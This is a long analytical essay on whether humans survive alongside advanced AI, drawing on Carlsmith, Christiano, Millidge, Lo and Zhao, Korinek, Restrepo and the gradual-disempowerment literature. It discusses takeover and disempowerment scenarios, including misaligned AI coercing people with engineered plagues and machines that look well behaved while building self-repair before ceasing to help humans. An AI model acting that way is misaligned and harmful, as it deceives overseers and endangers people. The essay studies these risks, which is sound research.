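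In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct it, and the things people value. When parents hire a guard for their sleeping children, the guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value. Carlsmith expects machines to outdo humans eventually at almost every kind of labour, and thinks only severe limits on competition could keep human work important. Human values might still compete successfully if capable machines acted on them, earning money and fighting wars for their owners and bringing back the proceeds.

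The survival of future human families depends on whether a power that protects them can compete with powers that protect nobody.

### Races that nobody wants

Competition can leave every competitor worse off. Two countries that fear each other may both build huge arsenals when both would prefer small ones. Powers racing to settle space might burn most of what they found to arrive first, although all would rather go slower and have more left. Carlsmith calls these negative-sum dynamics. He is fairly optimistic about them, because everyone involved wants to avoid them and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

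Such a race could kill humans even if nobody wanted them dead. Rival powers might cover the Earth with factories because any that held back would fall behind, even if all of them would have preferred to leave the planet alone. In that case, an agreement to leave it alone would save the human population. But the powers would make agreements for their own benefit, and if they cared nothing for humans, they could end their wasteful race by dividing up the Earth instead.

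### Copying a rival's strategy

Agreement is less useful against a rival whose goals give it an advantage. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a world where goals give no such advantage. In that world, for any strategy an AI with inhuman goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an equivalent one and gain about as much.

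Christiano builds on Jessica Taylor's argument that humans would keep most of their influence if they could compete as well as AI. Suppose AI that does not share human aims controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest, divided into 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can compete as well as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence, and humans together keep 99 per cent. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would dig the same mines and build the same weapons as one with the goal of sustaining human families, and the two would differ only in how they finally used what they had won.

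Christiano thinks the assumption is not really true but is close enough to be a good starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He worries most that people may not manage to build AI that shares their aims, in which case they could not copy what the other machines do. His point that humans are fragile matters at least as much for human continuity. A power that serves humans has to keep them alive, so a rival that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. Its opponents may have no equally good threat to make in return, though the rival's machines would need complex infrastructure, which is also vulnerable. If machines do whatever their owner wants, the rival might also defeat them without killing anyone, by changing the owner's mind.

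Christiano suggests that in an extreme case, machines could put people into storage and revive them later. This might protect human values, but nobody would be born in the meantime, and a conflict in space could last for millions of years.

Humans also spend most of what they have on living, which leaves less for competing. If the AI with 1 per cent of resources puts everything into influencing the future and humans put in a tenth of what they own, the AI accounts for about 9 per cent of the total effort. Christiano replies that a majority could tax savers to recover some of this lost influence. More generally, the majority can stop a minority from doing something dangerous instead of doing it too. Both replies assume that those who want humans to survive are still the majority.

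How much protecting humans would slow a power's growth depends on when the competition takes place. While people and machines share one planet, humans occupy most of the good land, and protecting them would mean giving up a great deal. Once machines could collect all the Sun's light, leaving the Earth its share would take only 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. If this reduced the power's growth rate by the same proportion, and growth could somehow continue at 3 per cent a year for a million years, the power would end up about one part in 74,000 smaller than a rival that protected no humans. That difference would hardly decide a war. The greater handicap by then would be the power's concern for a fragile population on a planet that every enemy could find.

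### Locusts

Carlsmith's hardest case is a being that wants, as an end in itself, to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls such beings locusts, though he later regretted the label because it suggests pests. A paperclip maker has a reason to stop burning resources, since it needs some to make paperclips. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn most of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Nobody could bargain with it to avoid this waste, because it would not see the waste as a loss.

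Locusts could arise without anyone building them deliberately. If a being that values growth for its own sake slightly more than others do gains a small advantage, selection could keep pushing its successors in the same direction. But Carlsmith admits that he chose this rival to make the problem as hard as possible. It would be astonishing if the strategy-stealing assumption held against every conceivable set of values, but humans only have to cope with rivals that actually arise. There may also be no single ranking of competitive strength, since, as Carlsmith points out, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

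The locusts might be conscious, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and consciousness may come with that sort of intelligence. Carlsmith suggests that one might feel about a world of such locusts roughly as one feels about nature. Their consciousness could matter a good deal to someone like Faggella, who hopes for a conscious successor, but it would not help a human population living on matter that the locusts wanted to use.

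The obvious answer is to forbid anyone to create such beings, and perhaps also to limit reproduction, weapons and settlement in space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such restraint, but he compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. A power that restrained competition would have to judge which new minds would become dangerous, and it could easily suppress harmless ones. It might become a tyranny, or protect its own members from better newcomers as guilds once did. It would also have to keep its values from drifting while still allowing itself to learn. Carlsmith leaves open whether this is possible.

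Locusts, like Bostrom's fitness-maximisers, could take almost everything without ending the human population, as long as they never took the solar system. How much restraint humans need therefore depends partly on whether a small territory can hold out against a much larger one.

### Attack and defence in space

Wiblin, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that known physics strongly favours the defender in a war between galaxies. If so, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. According to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), the defender has the advantage partly because machinery at home can launch an invasion fleet, but the fleet must carry its own fuel to slow down when it arrives.

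A rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light needs about 242 tonnes of fuel to stop one tonne of ship travelling at half the speed of light. The launch has to accelerate all of that fuel too.

A missile doesn't have to slow down when it reaches its target, and one tonne arriving at half the speed of light would release as much energy as about 3,300 one-megaton bombs. *Colder Wars*, an essay on the website gwern.net, argues that mutual deterrence, the threat of retaliation that restrained the nuclear powers, would not work in space, and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. The essay could be right even if distant territory is very hard to capture, since it might still be fairly easy to ruin.

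Destruction is the greater danger for humans. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, but warned that the most efficient giant structures might be easy targets because they could not dodge. The Earth can't dodge either, and anyone who knows its orbit can calculate its position centuries ahead. Humans spread across many shelters or worlds would be much harder to wipe out.

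If machines that did not care about humans took over the solar system, the same physics that favours defenders would protect them from any distant civilisation that wanted to rescue us.

### Whether competition creates what it is supposed to destroy

Bostrom and Carlsmith fear that competition would wear away most of what people value. In a December 2025 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) replies that competition produced those values in the first place.

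Millidge's first example is plankton, which live in much the same water, use the same sunlight and compete fiercely, yet no single species has displaced all the others. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the rest, and every successful species creates openings for others. If one species becomes very common, its rivals do better by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compares it to a coalition that forms against anyone about to seize power.

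He explains human kindness in a similar way. A group that cooperates is stronger than the same number of individuals acting alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with the anger that makes people punish cheats. Competing AIs might develop something similar if they had roughly equal power, could gain by trading, and could communicate and remember who had cheated them. They would also need a limited ability to calculate, because a being that can't work out whether each theft would benefit it does better with a general rule against stealing.

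Millidge sees several reasons why AIs might not meet these conditions. Some might be far more powerful than others. AIs that could read one another's minds would not need trust, and AIs that could merge might stop being separate parties. A clever enough AI could cooperate for as long as it benefited, and calculate the best moment to betray its partners. Even so, he thinks AIs might cooperate much more than people do, and could eventually join into enormous minds, perhaps into a single one.

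This is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce identical, ruthless maximisers, but a much weaker reason to expect humans to survive. In Millidge's account, cooperation depends on roughly equal power, which humans would not have. People became very good at cooperating with one another while they drove other species to extinction. The plankton are no better a precedent, because an ocean can stay full of different species for hundreds of millions of years while nearly every original species dies out.

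Millidge says he has no good answers about what humans should do in a world of many AIs. He suggests linking human brains directly to machines so that people could take part in the machine economy, but this leads back towards integration with machines and away from a lasting human population. His more useful suggestion is to make as many AIs as possible share human aims, so that they can band together against those that don't. If enough of these AIs matched the others in power, humans would not need to match them too.

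David Duvenaud, who helped organise the workshop where Millidge spoke, had looked for a convincing account of how this could go well. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, written after an earlier meeting, he says nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path where human interests are respected after AGI.

### Machines that need repair

Humans might also survive because machines need them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a November 2026 paper by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, works out when natural selection would favour machines that help the people they depend on. In the model, some machines behave in ways that lead to more copies of themselves, and they do not have to like humans or plan anything to do so.

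The model follows AI lineages. A lineage is a family of AI systems that share the same inherited pattern of behaviour, and usually the same code and infrastructure. Time passes in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting from about three months to a year. The rules are these:

1. In a normal cycle, a self-directed copy uses everything it earns to make more copies, and leaves *m* of them. An aligned copy spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to humans, and so leaves only *m*(1 − *c*).
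2. With probability *p*, the cycle brings a shock, such as a failure in shared software or a loss of power, that hits every copy at once.
3. After a shock, a lineage can restore itself to some extent. This autonomous restoration leaves h_A copies for each copy there was before.
4. Humans can restore copies too, and add h_H for each one they choose to help. They help an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1, their targeting is perfect. If it is one half, they might as well toss a coin.

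A lineage's inherited behaviour is the share *f* of its copies that act in the aligned way. Because growth compounds from cycle to cycle, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. With perfect targeting, this is

*p* log(h_A + *f* h_H) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *c f*)).

A larger aligned share raises the first term, because humans restore more of the lineage after a shock, and lowers the second, because the service uses up earnings in normal times. The best share is where the gain from helping humans a little more exactly balances the loss:

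*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) h_A/h_H.

Alignment works here like insurance. It is worth more when shocks are frequent and the service is cheap, and worth less to a lineage that can repair itself. If humans make mistakes, the formula becomes

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(h_A/h_H)/(2*s* − 1),

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any above 1 as 1. The middle term reflects the repairs that self-directed copies get by mistake. At *s* = ½, selection favours no alignment at all, however much machines depend on people. A lineage that made humanity healthier and more numerous would pay for the service alone, and its competitors would enjoy the benefits as well.

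### How much help humans need

Selection might favour some help for humans but not enough to keep them alive. Lo and Zhao therefore add a human population that grows at a rate *g* without machines. Machines change this rate by

influence × [*f b* − (1 − *f*)*d*],

where *b* is the benefit of aligned activity, *d* is the harm of self-directed activity, and influence rises with the number of machines per person. If influence approaches a limit *L*, humans can keep growing as machines multiply only if the aligned share is above

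f_req = (*d* − *g*/*L*)/(*b* + *d*).

If influence has no limit, the required share is *d*/(*b* + *d*). A required share of 0.10 would then mean that aligned activity does nine times as much good as self-directed activity does harm. If the good and harm were equal, the required share would be one half.

If the shock probability is 0.02, the service cost is 0.10, targeting is perfect and the required share is 0.10, insurance alone would justify an aligned share of 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. The table shows how this share falls as machines get better at repairing themselves. Its third column gives the machines' net effect on human growth under unlimited influence, in units where the harm *d* is 1 and the benefit *b* is 9.

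| h_A/h_H | Aligned share favoured | Net effect on humans | Humans in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.151 | +0.51 | grow |
| 0.10 | 0.102 | +0.02 | grow |
| 0.15 | 0.053 | −0.47 | decline towards zero |
| 0.25 | 0 | −1.00 | decline towards zero |

The dividing line is at a ratio of about 0.102, and alignment disappears entirely at about 0.204. Between the two, selection still favours machines that do something for people, but these machines don't help enough to offset the harm the others do. This would be hard to see early on, because while machines were few, their influence would be small, and humans would keep growing at a ratio of 0.15 much as at 0.05.

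The aligned share falls quickly when people make mistakes. At a ratio of 0.05, it stays above 0.10 only if people direct their help correctly more than 95.7 per cent of the time. Below 89.1 per cent, selection favours no alignment.

The outcomes in the last column also require machines to be able to outgrow humans without human help. With *M* cycles in a human generation, the condition is

*M* × [*p* log h_A + (1 − *p*) log *m*] > *g*.

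Suppose a generation lasts fifty cycles, and an unaided lineage grows by 20 per cent in each normal cycle and keeps a twentieth of its copies after a shock. Fifty cycles would typically include one shock. The 49 normal cycles multiply the lineage about 7,600 times and the shock cuts it to a twentieth, so it ends up about 380 times larger and easily meets the condition. If it grew by only 5 per cent in each normal cycle, it would shrink to about half its original size, and the table's predictions would not apply.

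### How machines could stop needing people

A lineage can move from the first row of the table to the third without better technology, simply by making more copies. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of repair after each shock, each copy gets less help as the number of copies grows. Tripling the number raises the ratio from 0.05 to 0.15, and at 20 per cent growth this would take six or seven normal cycles. Alignment ends altogether when the number reaches a little over four times the original.

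A lineage could also spend some of its earnings on repairing itself. In the example, if h_H is 1, each unit of earnings spent on helping humans yields ten units of restoration. If a unit spent on the lineage's own repair capacity yielded more than ten, selection would immediately switch to favoring self-repair, and the aligned share would drop straight to zero. Humans might have very little warning, because the machines could look well behaved until a modest technical improvement made self-repair yield more than helping people.

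People could also stop checking which machines deserve help, since checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the alignment it produces. In a version of the model where the benefit is shared equally, people who don't check leave more descendants than those who do. Checking dies out, followed by alignment, and the human population can then decline to zero. It seems odd to treat careful checking as an inherited trait, since governments could pay inspectors out of taxes, though rival governments might each leave the expense to the others.

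Chance also matters. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting conditions, in which a larger human population could repair more machines. In 52 per cent of them, the aligned share rose above the required level within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing. One successful run had five shocks in the first human generation, while one failed run had only one. Early shocks helped people by holding back the machines until the human population had grown.

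By contrast, Lo and Zhao prove that machines cannot drive the human population to zero if they cannot repair themselves at all, provided that the machines' influence has an upper limit. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer machines, so each shock does the machines more damage. With fewer machines, the harm to people falls and the population can recover. If people became unable to repair anything, and the probability of a shock were 0.02 per cycle, there would be about a 64 per cent chance of a shock destroying the machines within fifty cycles.

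This protection is weaker than it sounds. A population in the model can fall to a thousandth of a person and still recover, but a real population dies out when too few people remain to find partners and raise children. The protection also requires that humans never teach machines to maintain themselves, even though factories that run without people are among the most valuable things AI could provide.

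### What the model assumes

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has a record of the kind of shock they describe, so its frequency can't be estimated from past cases. They drew 400,000 combinations of values from broad ranges, assuming that machines could not repair themselves and that people offered only repairs. The favoured share exceeded the required share in 2.4 per cent of cases. When they made four of the ranges more favourable to humans, the figure rose to 99.7 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, and the difference between them shows how little the model can predict until someone measures the values it depends on.

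The model's treatment of humans is particularly simple. It does not include how machines raise or lower human numbers, whether by curing diseases, taking land or changing how many children people want. It assumes that the human population would grow steadily if left alone, which is no longer true of many countries. It also assumes that services to people raise population growth, although people in rich countries have better medicine and far fewer children than their ancestors did.

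The model treats the harm done by self-directed activity as fixed, but it would actually depend on where the machines were and what they needed. If they moved into space and left a reserve on Earth, their influence on humans might stay small however numerous they became. In the formula, the required share falls to zero when the greatest possible harm, *d* × *L*, is no larger than *g*, so humans could survive among machines that did nothing for them. The harm could also be worse than the model allows, for example if the machines began by taking the farmland people most needed.

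In the main model, copies within a lineage act independently, so some can help humans while others don't. But systems that share the same weights might all act alike. Selection would then favour either full alignment or none, and the limit on self-repair would be much stricter. With the example's numbers, selection would favour alignment only if h_A/h_H were below about 0.006. At a ratio of 0.05, the human population can grow if copies act independently, but humans would get no help if copies all act alike.

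Selection can also be slow. In simulations where machines began highly aligned, the median time for the aligned share of activity to get close to the level selection favoured ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles. At fifty cycles per human generation, that is about 12 to 45 generations, or at least several centuries. In one case, most activity was still aligned after the first human generation, even though the aligned share was falling toward a level too low for humans to survive. A good first century with machines would therefore be weak evidence about the next ten thousand years.

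Neither side plans ahead in the model. Machines that planned ahead would have a reason to build up their own means of repair before they stopped helping people, and people would then lose the protection that the machines' dependence gives them. People who planned ahead could try to keep machines dependent, or agree not to repair any lineage that harmed them. They could also pay machines for good behaviour in normal times. With perfect targeting and a service cost of 0.10, a reward worth a tenth of a copy's normal earnings would cover the cost, and selection would then favour full alignment even if shocks were rare. But people would have to pay every copy, so they would need an income of at least a tenth of what the machines earned, however large the machine economy became.

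## Whether people without economic value could keep a living

People need an income to buy food and land or to pay machines to behave well. Most adults now earn one by working or depend on someone who does. If machines could do all the work more cheaply, people might lose their living even if no one attacked them or broke a law. Wages would fall, rents would rise, and fewer people each year could afford to raise a child.

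### What is scarce in each age

The economist Anton Korinek divides economic history by what is scarce. In the Malthusian age, before the Industrial Revolution, output *Y* depended on technology *A*, land *T* and labour *L*, as Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes it:

*Y* = *A* *F*(*T*, *L*).

Nobody could make more land, but people could have more children, and they did so until an extra worker added only enough to keep himself alive. In the industrial age, capital *K* (factories and tools) took the place of land:

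*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L*).

Capital could multiply much faster than people, so labour became the scarce input, and in advanced countries its average return rose to about twenty times what a person needs to survive. With AGI and capable robots, machines *M* can do whatever a worker can:

*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*).

The plus sign means that each machine counts as another worker, rather than as a tool for workers to use, like a loom. Since factories can keep producing these machines, labour stops being scarce and its value falls.

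This would be worse than a return to the Malthusian age, when wages had a floor. Workers had to eat, so when wages fell too low, fewer children survived and labour became scarce again. Machines can keep multiplying until wages fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be much less than a human needs to live.

Wages might rise before they fall. In simulations Korinek ran with Donghyun Suh, if machines take twenty years to become able to do every task, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy settles into growth of 18 per cent a year. If machines take five years, the collapse starts in the third year. But if there are always some tasks that machines can't do or that people choose not to give them, wages can keep growing, or can recover after a collapse.

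### Why comparative advantage may not feed anyone

Some economists, including Noah Smith, use Ricardo's argument from comparative advantage to say that people will always have something to sell, even to machines that are better at everything. Yudkowsky rejected the argument as a guarantee of survival. People can starve even if the argument is correct, as a small example shows.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in a day, while a person can write one report or cook ten meals. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal it could write five reports, while the person could write only a tenth of a report in the time they take to cook one. The machine's owner therefore gains by hiring the person to cook. The person's ten meals save half a day of the machine's time, so the person can charge up to the price of half a machine-day, which is a very good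 wage while machines are rare.

Now suppose that owners copy the machine until they run short of land for solar panels. Each machine uses one kilowatt, and a hectare of panels supplies about 100 kilowatts on average, so a hectare can run 100 machines. Ignoring the cost of hardware, competition between owners pushes the price of a day's machine work down to a day's rent on a hundredth of a hectare. The cook's wage falls to half of that, the rent on a two-hundredth of a hectare. But feeding a person takes about a fifth of a hectare of cropland, and the landowner will not rent it to a farmer for less than machine owners would pay, so the cook's wage buys only a fortieth of the food the cook needs.

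Both sides still gain when people trade with machines, as Ricardo's argument requires. But Korinek points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the gains change over time, and that people's terms of trade could become much worse.

The example describes a late stage, because hardware now costs far more than the land under its panels. If hardware cost 39 times as much as that land, the cook could just afford to eat. More efficient food production would also help. If machines could turn electricity into food with an efficiency of 20 per cent, feeding the cook's 100-watt body would take 500 watts. That is half of what a machine uses, so the wage would cover food but nothing else. The laws of economics therefore neither guarantee a living wage nor rule one out.

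Customers may also prefer a human for some work, however good the machines are. Korinek's examples include football, ballet, religious rites, and therapy from someone who has suffered too. He expects much of this demand to shrink as choosing a human means giving up better and better machine services. Even if the demand lasted, it would not solve the problem for humans as a group. If only humans pay for this work, the money just circulates among them, and they still need something to offer the owners of land and energy.

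### What labour earns when computing power can replace it

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, reaches a more hopeful result. He makes two main assumptions. The first is that AGI exists, so that for every kind of work, including physical work, some finite amount of computing power can do what a person does. The second is that total computing power, *Q*, grows without limit. He also assumes a competitive economy that gets the most output it can from its resources and pays each resource what it adds to output.

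Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, the amount they could do would stay fixed and limit growth, so the economy would grow more if machines did that part too. People may still do bottleneck work alongside machines, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

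In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

*Y* = *A*[*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*) *H*(*s*)].

Here *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*, and *A* is now the output from one unit of computing power. CEU(*s*), short for "compute-equivalent units", is the computing power needed to replace one such person at the most computationally demanding task they can do. Their wage is therefore

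*W*(*s*) = *A* × CEU(*s*).

People earn the value of the computing power their work saves. If replacing a plumber for a day takes computing power that could otherwise produce $300 worth of goods, the plumber earns $300 a day, even if the economy becomes a million times larger.

Supplementary work that isn't automated pays less than this limit, since otherwise it would be worth automating. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated, but his paper raises this only as a possibility. Even if it happened, people would have familiar jobs but their pay wouldn't rise.

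Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all computers together might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher brain estimate, eight billion people would then provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo proves that total wages would never be lower than before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would make what they used to earn. If that were more than they earned in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But the economy already produces as much as it can, so they must be earning at least as much as they did before AGI.

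The proof works only if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need fields and fuel, and the AGI economy would compete with them for both. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and income from land would still rise combined. Tenants might not benefit, however, because all of the gain could go to landlords, such as the owner of the field in the example of the cook.

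Restrepo also considers machines that do science and so improve technology, making each unit of computing power more productive. His formula implies that wages then keep rising, though more slowly than output. These wages would keep people alive only if they rose faster than the price of the land and energy people needed.

### Living on a small share of a large economy

If almost all income goes to owners, people could try to live as owners. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, and a household has assets that bring in $10,000, or one ten-billionth of the total. The economy grows by 18 per cent a year, as in Korinek's twenty-year scenario. The household's share of it shrinks by 5 per cent a year, because the household spends much of its return and pays taxes, and because companies issue new shares to others. After *t* years, its income is

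$10,000 × (1.18 × 0.95)^*t*.

After fifty years the household receives about $3 million a year, although its share is only a thirteenth of what it was. If its share shrank by 20 per cent a year instead, it would end up with about $560 a year. Its income would fall over time if the share shrank by more than roughly 15.3 per cent a year, the rate that would result if the household spent its entire return and its wealth stayed constant.

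Rent could ruin even the more fortunate household. Suppose it starts by paying $5,000 a year for its home and the land that grows its food, and rents rise as fast as the economy because nobody can make more land. In the fourteenth year, the rent would exceed the household's whole income, even though that income could buy more than four times as many machine-made goods as at the start if their prices had not changed. Rents might rise more slowly. Korinek notes that expensive land has encouraged people to build upwards and might lead machines to settle beyond Earth. If rents rose by only 10 per cent a year, the household could keep paying them.

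To live on property for many generations, then, people would need several things to go right:

- Courts and registries, probably run by machines, would have to go on honouring the claims of owners who could neither check the records nor force anyone to respect them.
- Each family's share could shrink only more slowly than the economy grew. Growth of 18 per cent cannot last for ever, and once it stopped, even slow losses would matter. A share that shrank by 0.1 per cent a year would fall to about one part in 22,000 of its original size in ten thousand years.
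- Governments would have to refrain from taking the property, whether by decree or by taxation. A tax on the market value of land could drive out a family that owned its farm outright.
- People would need land at a price they could pay. Owning it would be safest, or living in a reserve that nobody could sell.

The poorer half of the world's population owns only about 2 per cent of its wealth, so billions of people would have almost nothing to live on if they lost their wages. Korinek proposes giving "a small sliver" of the growing output to workers whose labour has lost its value. Paying $10,000 a year to eight billion people would take $80 trillion, or four-fifths of a $100 trillion economy. After twenty years of 18 per cent growth, the same payments would take less than 3 per cent of the economy, and after forty years about a tenth of one per cent. They would be hardest to afford at the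 beginning, but they could be needed early, because wages start to collapse in the third year of Korinek's fastest scenario. Rising rents could also reduce what $10,000 buys.

### States and markets that need people less

Both property and payments depend on a state willing to enforce them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and markets have served people fairly well partly because these systems needed people to function. People influence them deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because they are needed, since businesses depend on customers with wages, governments on taxpayers, and rulers on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

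People could lose their living gradually as machines replaced them. In the United States, wages and salaries have long made up about 60 per cent of the economy, and household spending about 70 per cent. If people lost their wages, much of that spending would stop, and companies would have less reason to produce what people need. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. Automated police could stop a protest before it grew. All this could happen even if every machine obeyed its instructions, because companies and ministries that didn't replace people would fall behind.

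Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The second threatens the human population directly. Machines could outbid people for land and energy, and suppliers might stop maintaining things that only humans use. People might then not have enough to eat, even if entertainment were cheap and unlimited.

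The paper cites Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. This is a good example of relative disempowerment, since the aristocrats didn't die out and many of their families still have their estates. The paper also quotes a much darker forecast from another researcher, Andrew Critch. He sees a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, with the last survivors probably dying in the 2040s, once automated industries can sustain themselves without people.

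People living on payments from the state would still be in danger, because the state would control their income. They would also have lost the power over the state that they had when their taxes funded it.

The comparison with oil states is partly reassuring. Kuwait and Qatar need little tax from their citizens, yet support them generously. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But in Equatorial Guinea, a small elite took much of the oil money while most people stayed poor. Whether a government looks after people it doesn't need seems to depend a good deal on the institutions it had when the money arrived. That is a reason to establish strong rights to an income before wages collapse.

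Most societies support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work again. But voters agree to this because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Machines would have no such reason, so the precedent is useful only while humans decide how to spend public money.

People might notice what was happening and stop it, especially if their own AI systems gave them honest advice, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would speak for people's interests. But they argue that countries that gave up some of the benefits of AI to protect their citizens would lose ground to countries that didn't, so limits on AI influence would mostly be stopgaps unless governments coordinated.

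*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption is questionable because chip factories and power stations will need human workers and public order for some time, and hungry people could shut them down. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the alternative might be a violent crisis.

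The step from losing influence to dying out is the weakest in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues say that human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources. That would matter much less once machines could use the rest of the solar system. The most dangerous time would be before then, when machines no longer needed people but still competed with them for land and electricity.

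### Whether rivalry makes states neglect their people

A government that wanted to look after its citizens might find that it could not afford to. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued this in July 2025 at the workshop Duvenaud helped organise, presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, sets out the steps:

1. The way a society is organised affects how well its people live.
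2. It also affects how well the society competes with others.
3. Competition therefore selects some institutions over others.
4. When competition is strong enough, a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off, by giving an advantage to institutions that treat them badly.

In a 2024 paper that Kulveit and colleagues quote, MacInnes and his co-authors write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". Grain farming may be an example. Grain is easy to store and tax, so it helped rulers feed armies, although many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them.

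Schaeffer, who was in the audience, could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The first three steps are close to truisms, so the argument depends on how strong competition is and which institutions it favours. For much of the last two centuries, it often favoured institutions that were good for ordinary people. States needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, which encouraged them to build schools and extend the vote. If machines did the work and the fighting, a state facing the same competition would gain by spending its school budget on machines.

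Levine and Modica reach a similarly gloomy result in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, using a formal model in which more powerful societies have an advantage in conflict. When outsiders have little influence, one society tends to dominate, and in their example it has high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. So the end of rivalry would not necessarily help people if the dominant society had won by neglecting them.

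Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied to MacInnes at the workshop. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves welfare under some conditions, such as when only two compete.

The number of states could matter because each of two rivals can watch the other and stop protecting its own citizens if the other does. Suppose two governments each value a year at 3 points if both protect their citizens, and at 2 if neither does. A government that stops while its rival continues gets 4 points that year. If the rival then stops too, the first government gains one point once and loses one in every later year. It does better to keep protecting its citizens if it values each year more than half as much as the year before. With twenty states, it is harder to punish one without harming the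 rest.

In this simple game, though, protection lasts only because both governments already care about welfare and because a year's lead isn't enough to win outright. Rapid progress in AI could make a short lead decisive. MacInnes's conclusion applies only when competition is strong enough, so he and Patell could both be right about different worlds. A world dominated by the United States and China might be close to Patell's case, at least until independent machines or settlements in space became powers of their own.

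After hearing both, Duvenaud concluded that there is "basically no plan or positive vision out there". He worried that holding a workshop might even give the impression that experts had the problem under control. The organisers held another workshop on the subject in Berkeley in May 2026. Their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists as an open question whether any equilibrium preserves human values that are not competitive. The programme included a talk by Seb Krier on bargaining at scale and one by Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future".

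## Whether humans would go on having human children

Even if people have a secure income, enough land and a protector that no rival can overthrow, the human population could still end if people stopped having children, or if their children grew up and chose to become something other than human.

### Long lives and few births

In a population of constant size, births replace deaths. If people live *L* years on average, about one person in *L* dies each year, so

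births per year = population / life expectancy.

A stable population of ten billion people who live for 80 years has 125 million births a year, and about 22 per cent of its people are under 18. If they live for 1,000 years, it has 10 million births a year, and less than 2 per cent are under 18. A town of 20,000 would go from 250 births a year to 20, enough for one school class. Women would have about two children each in either case, but a mother of two who lived for 1,000 years would spend at most 36 of them with a child under 18.

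Humanity would continue in such a world, even if many adults went years without speaking to a child. But ending ageing would not automatically produce this balance. The population could also grow, or have so few births that it became almost childless.

The usual worry about very long lives is population growth, and *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, a conversation with two demographers, begins with it. Suppose nobody aged, and accidents and other causes killed one person in a thousand each year. If people went on having 125 million children a year, a population of ten billion would grow to more than 80 billion in a thousand years. It would level off only near 125 billion, where deaths would equal births.

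If births rose along with the population, there would be no ceiling on its size. A population growing at 0.1 per cent a year multiplies by about 22,000 in ten thousand years. Ten billion people would become 220 trillion, or about three for every two square metres of land on Earth. If women lived for a thousand years, they would need only about four children each to sustain this growth rate.

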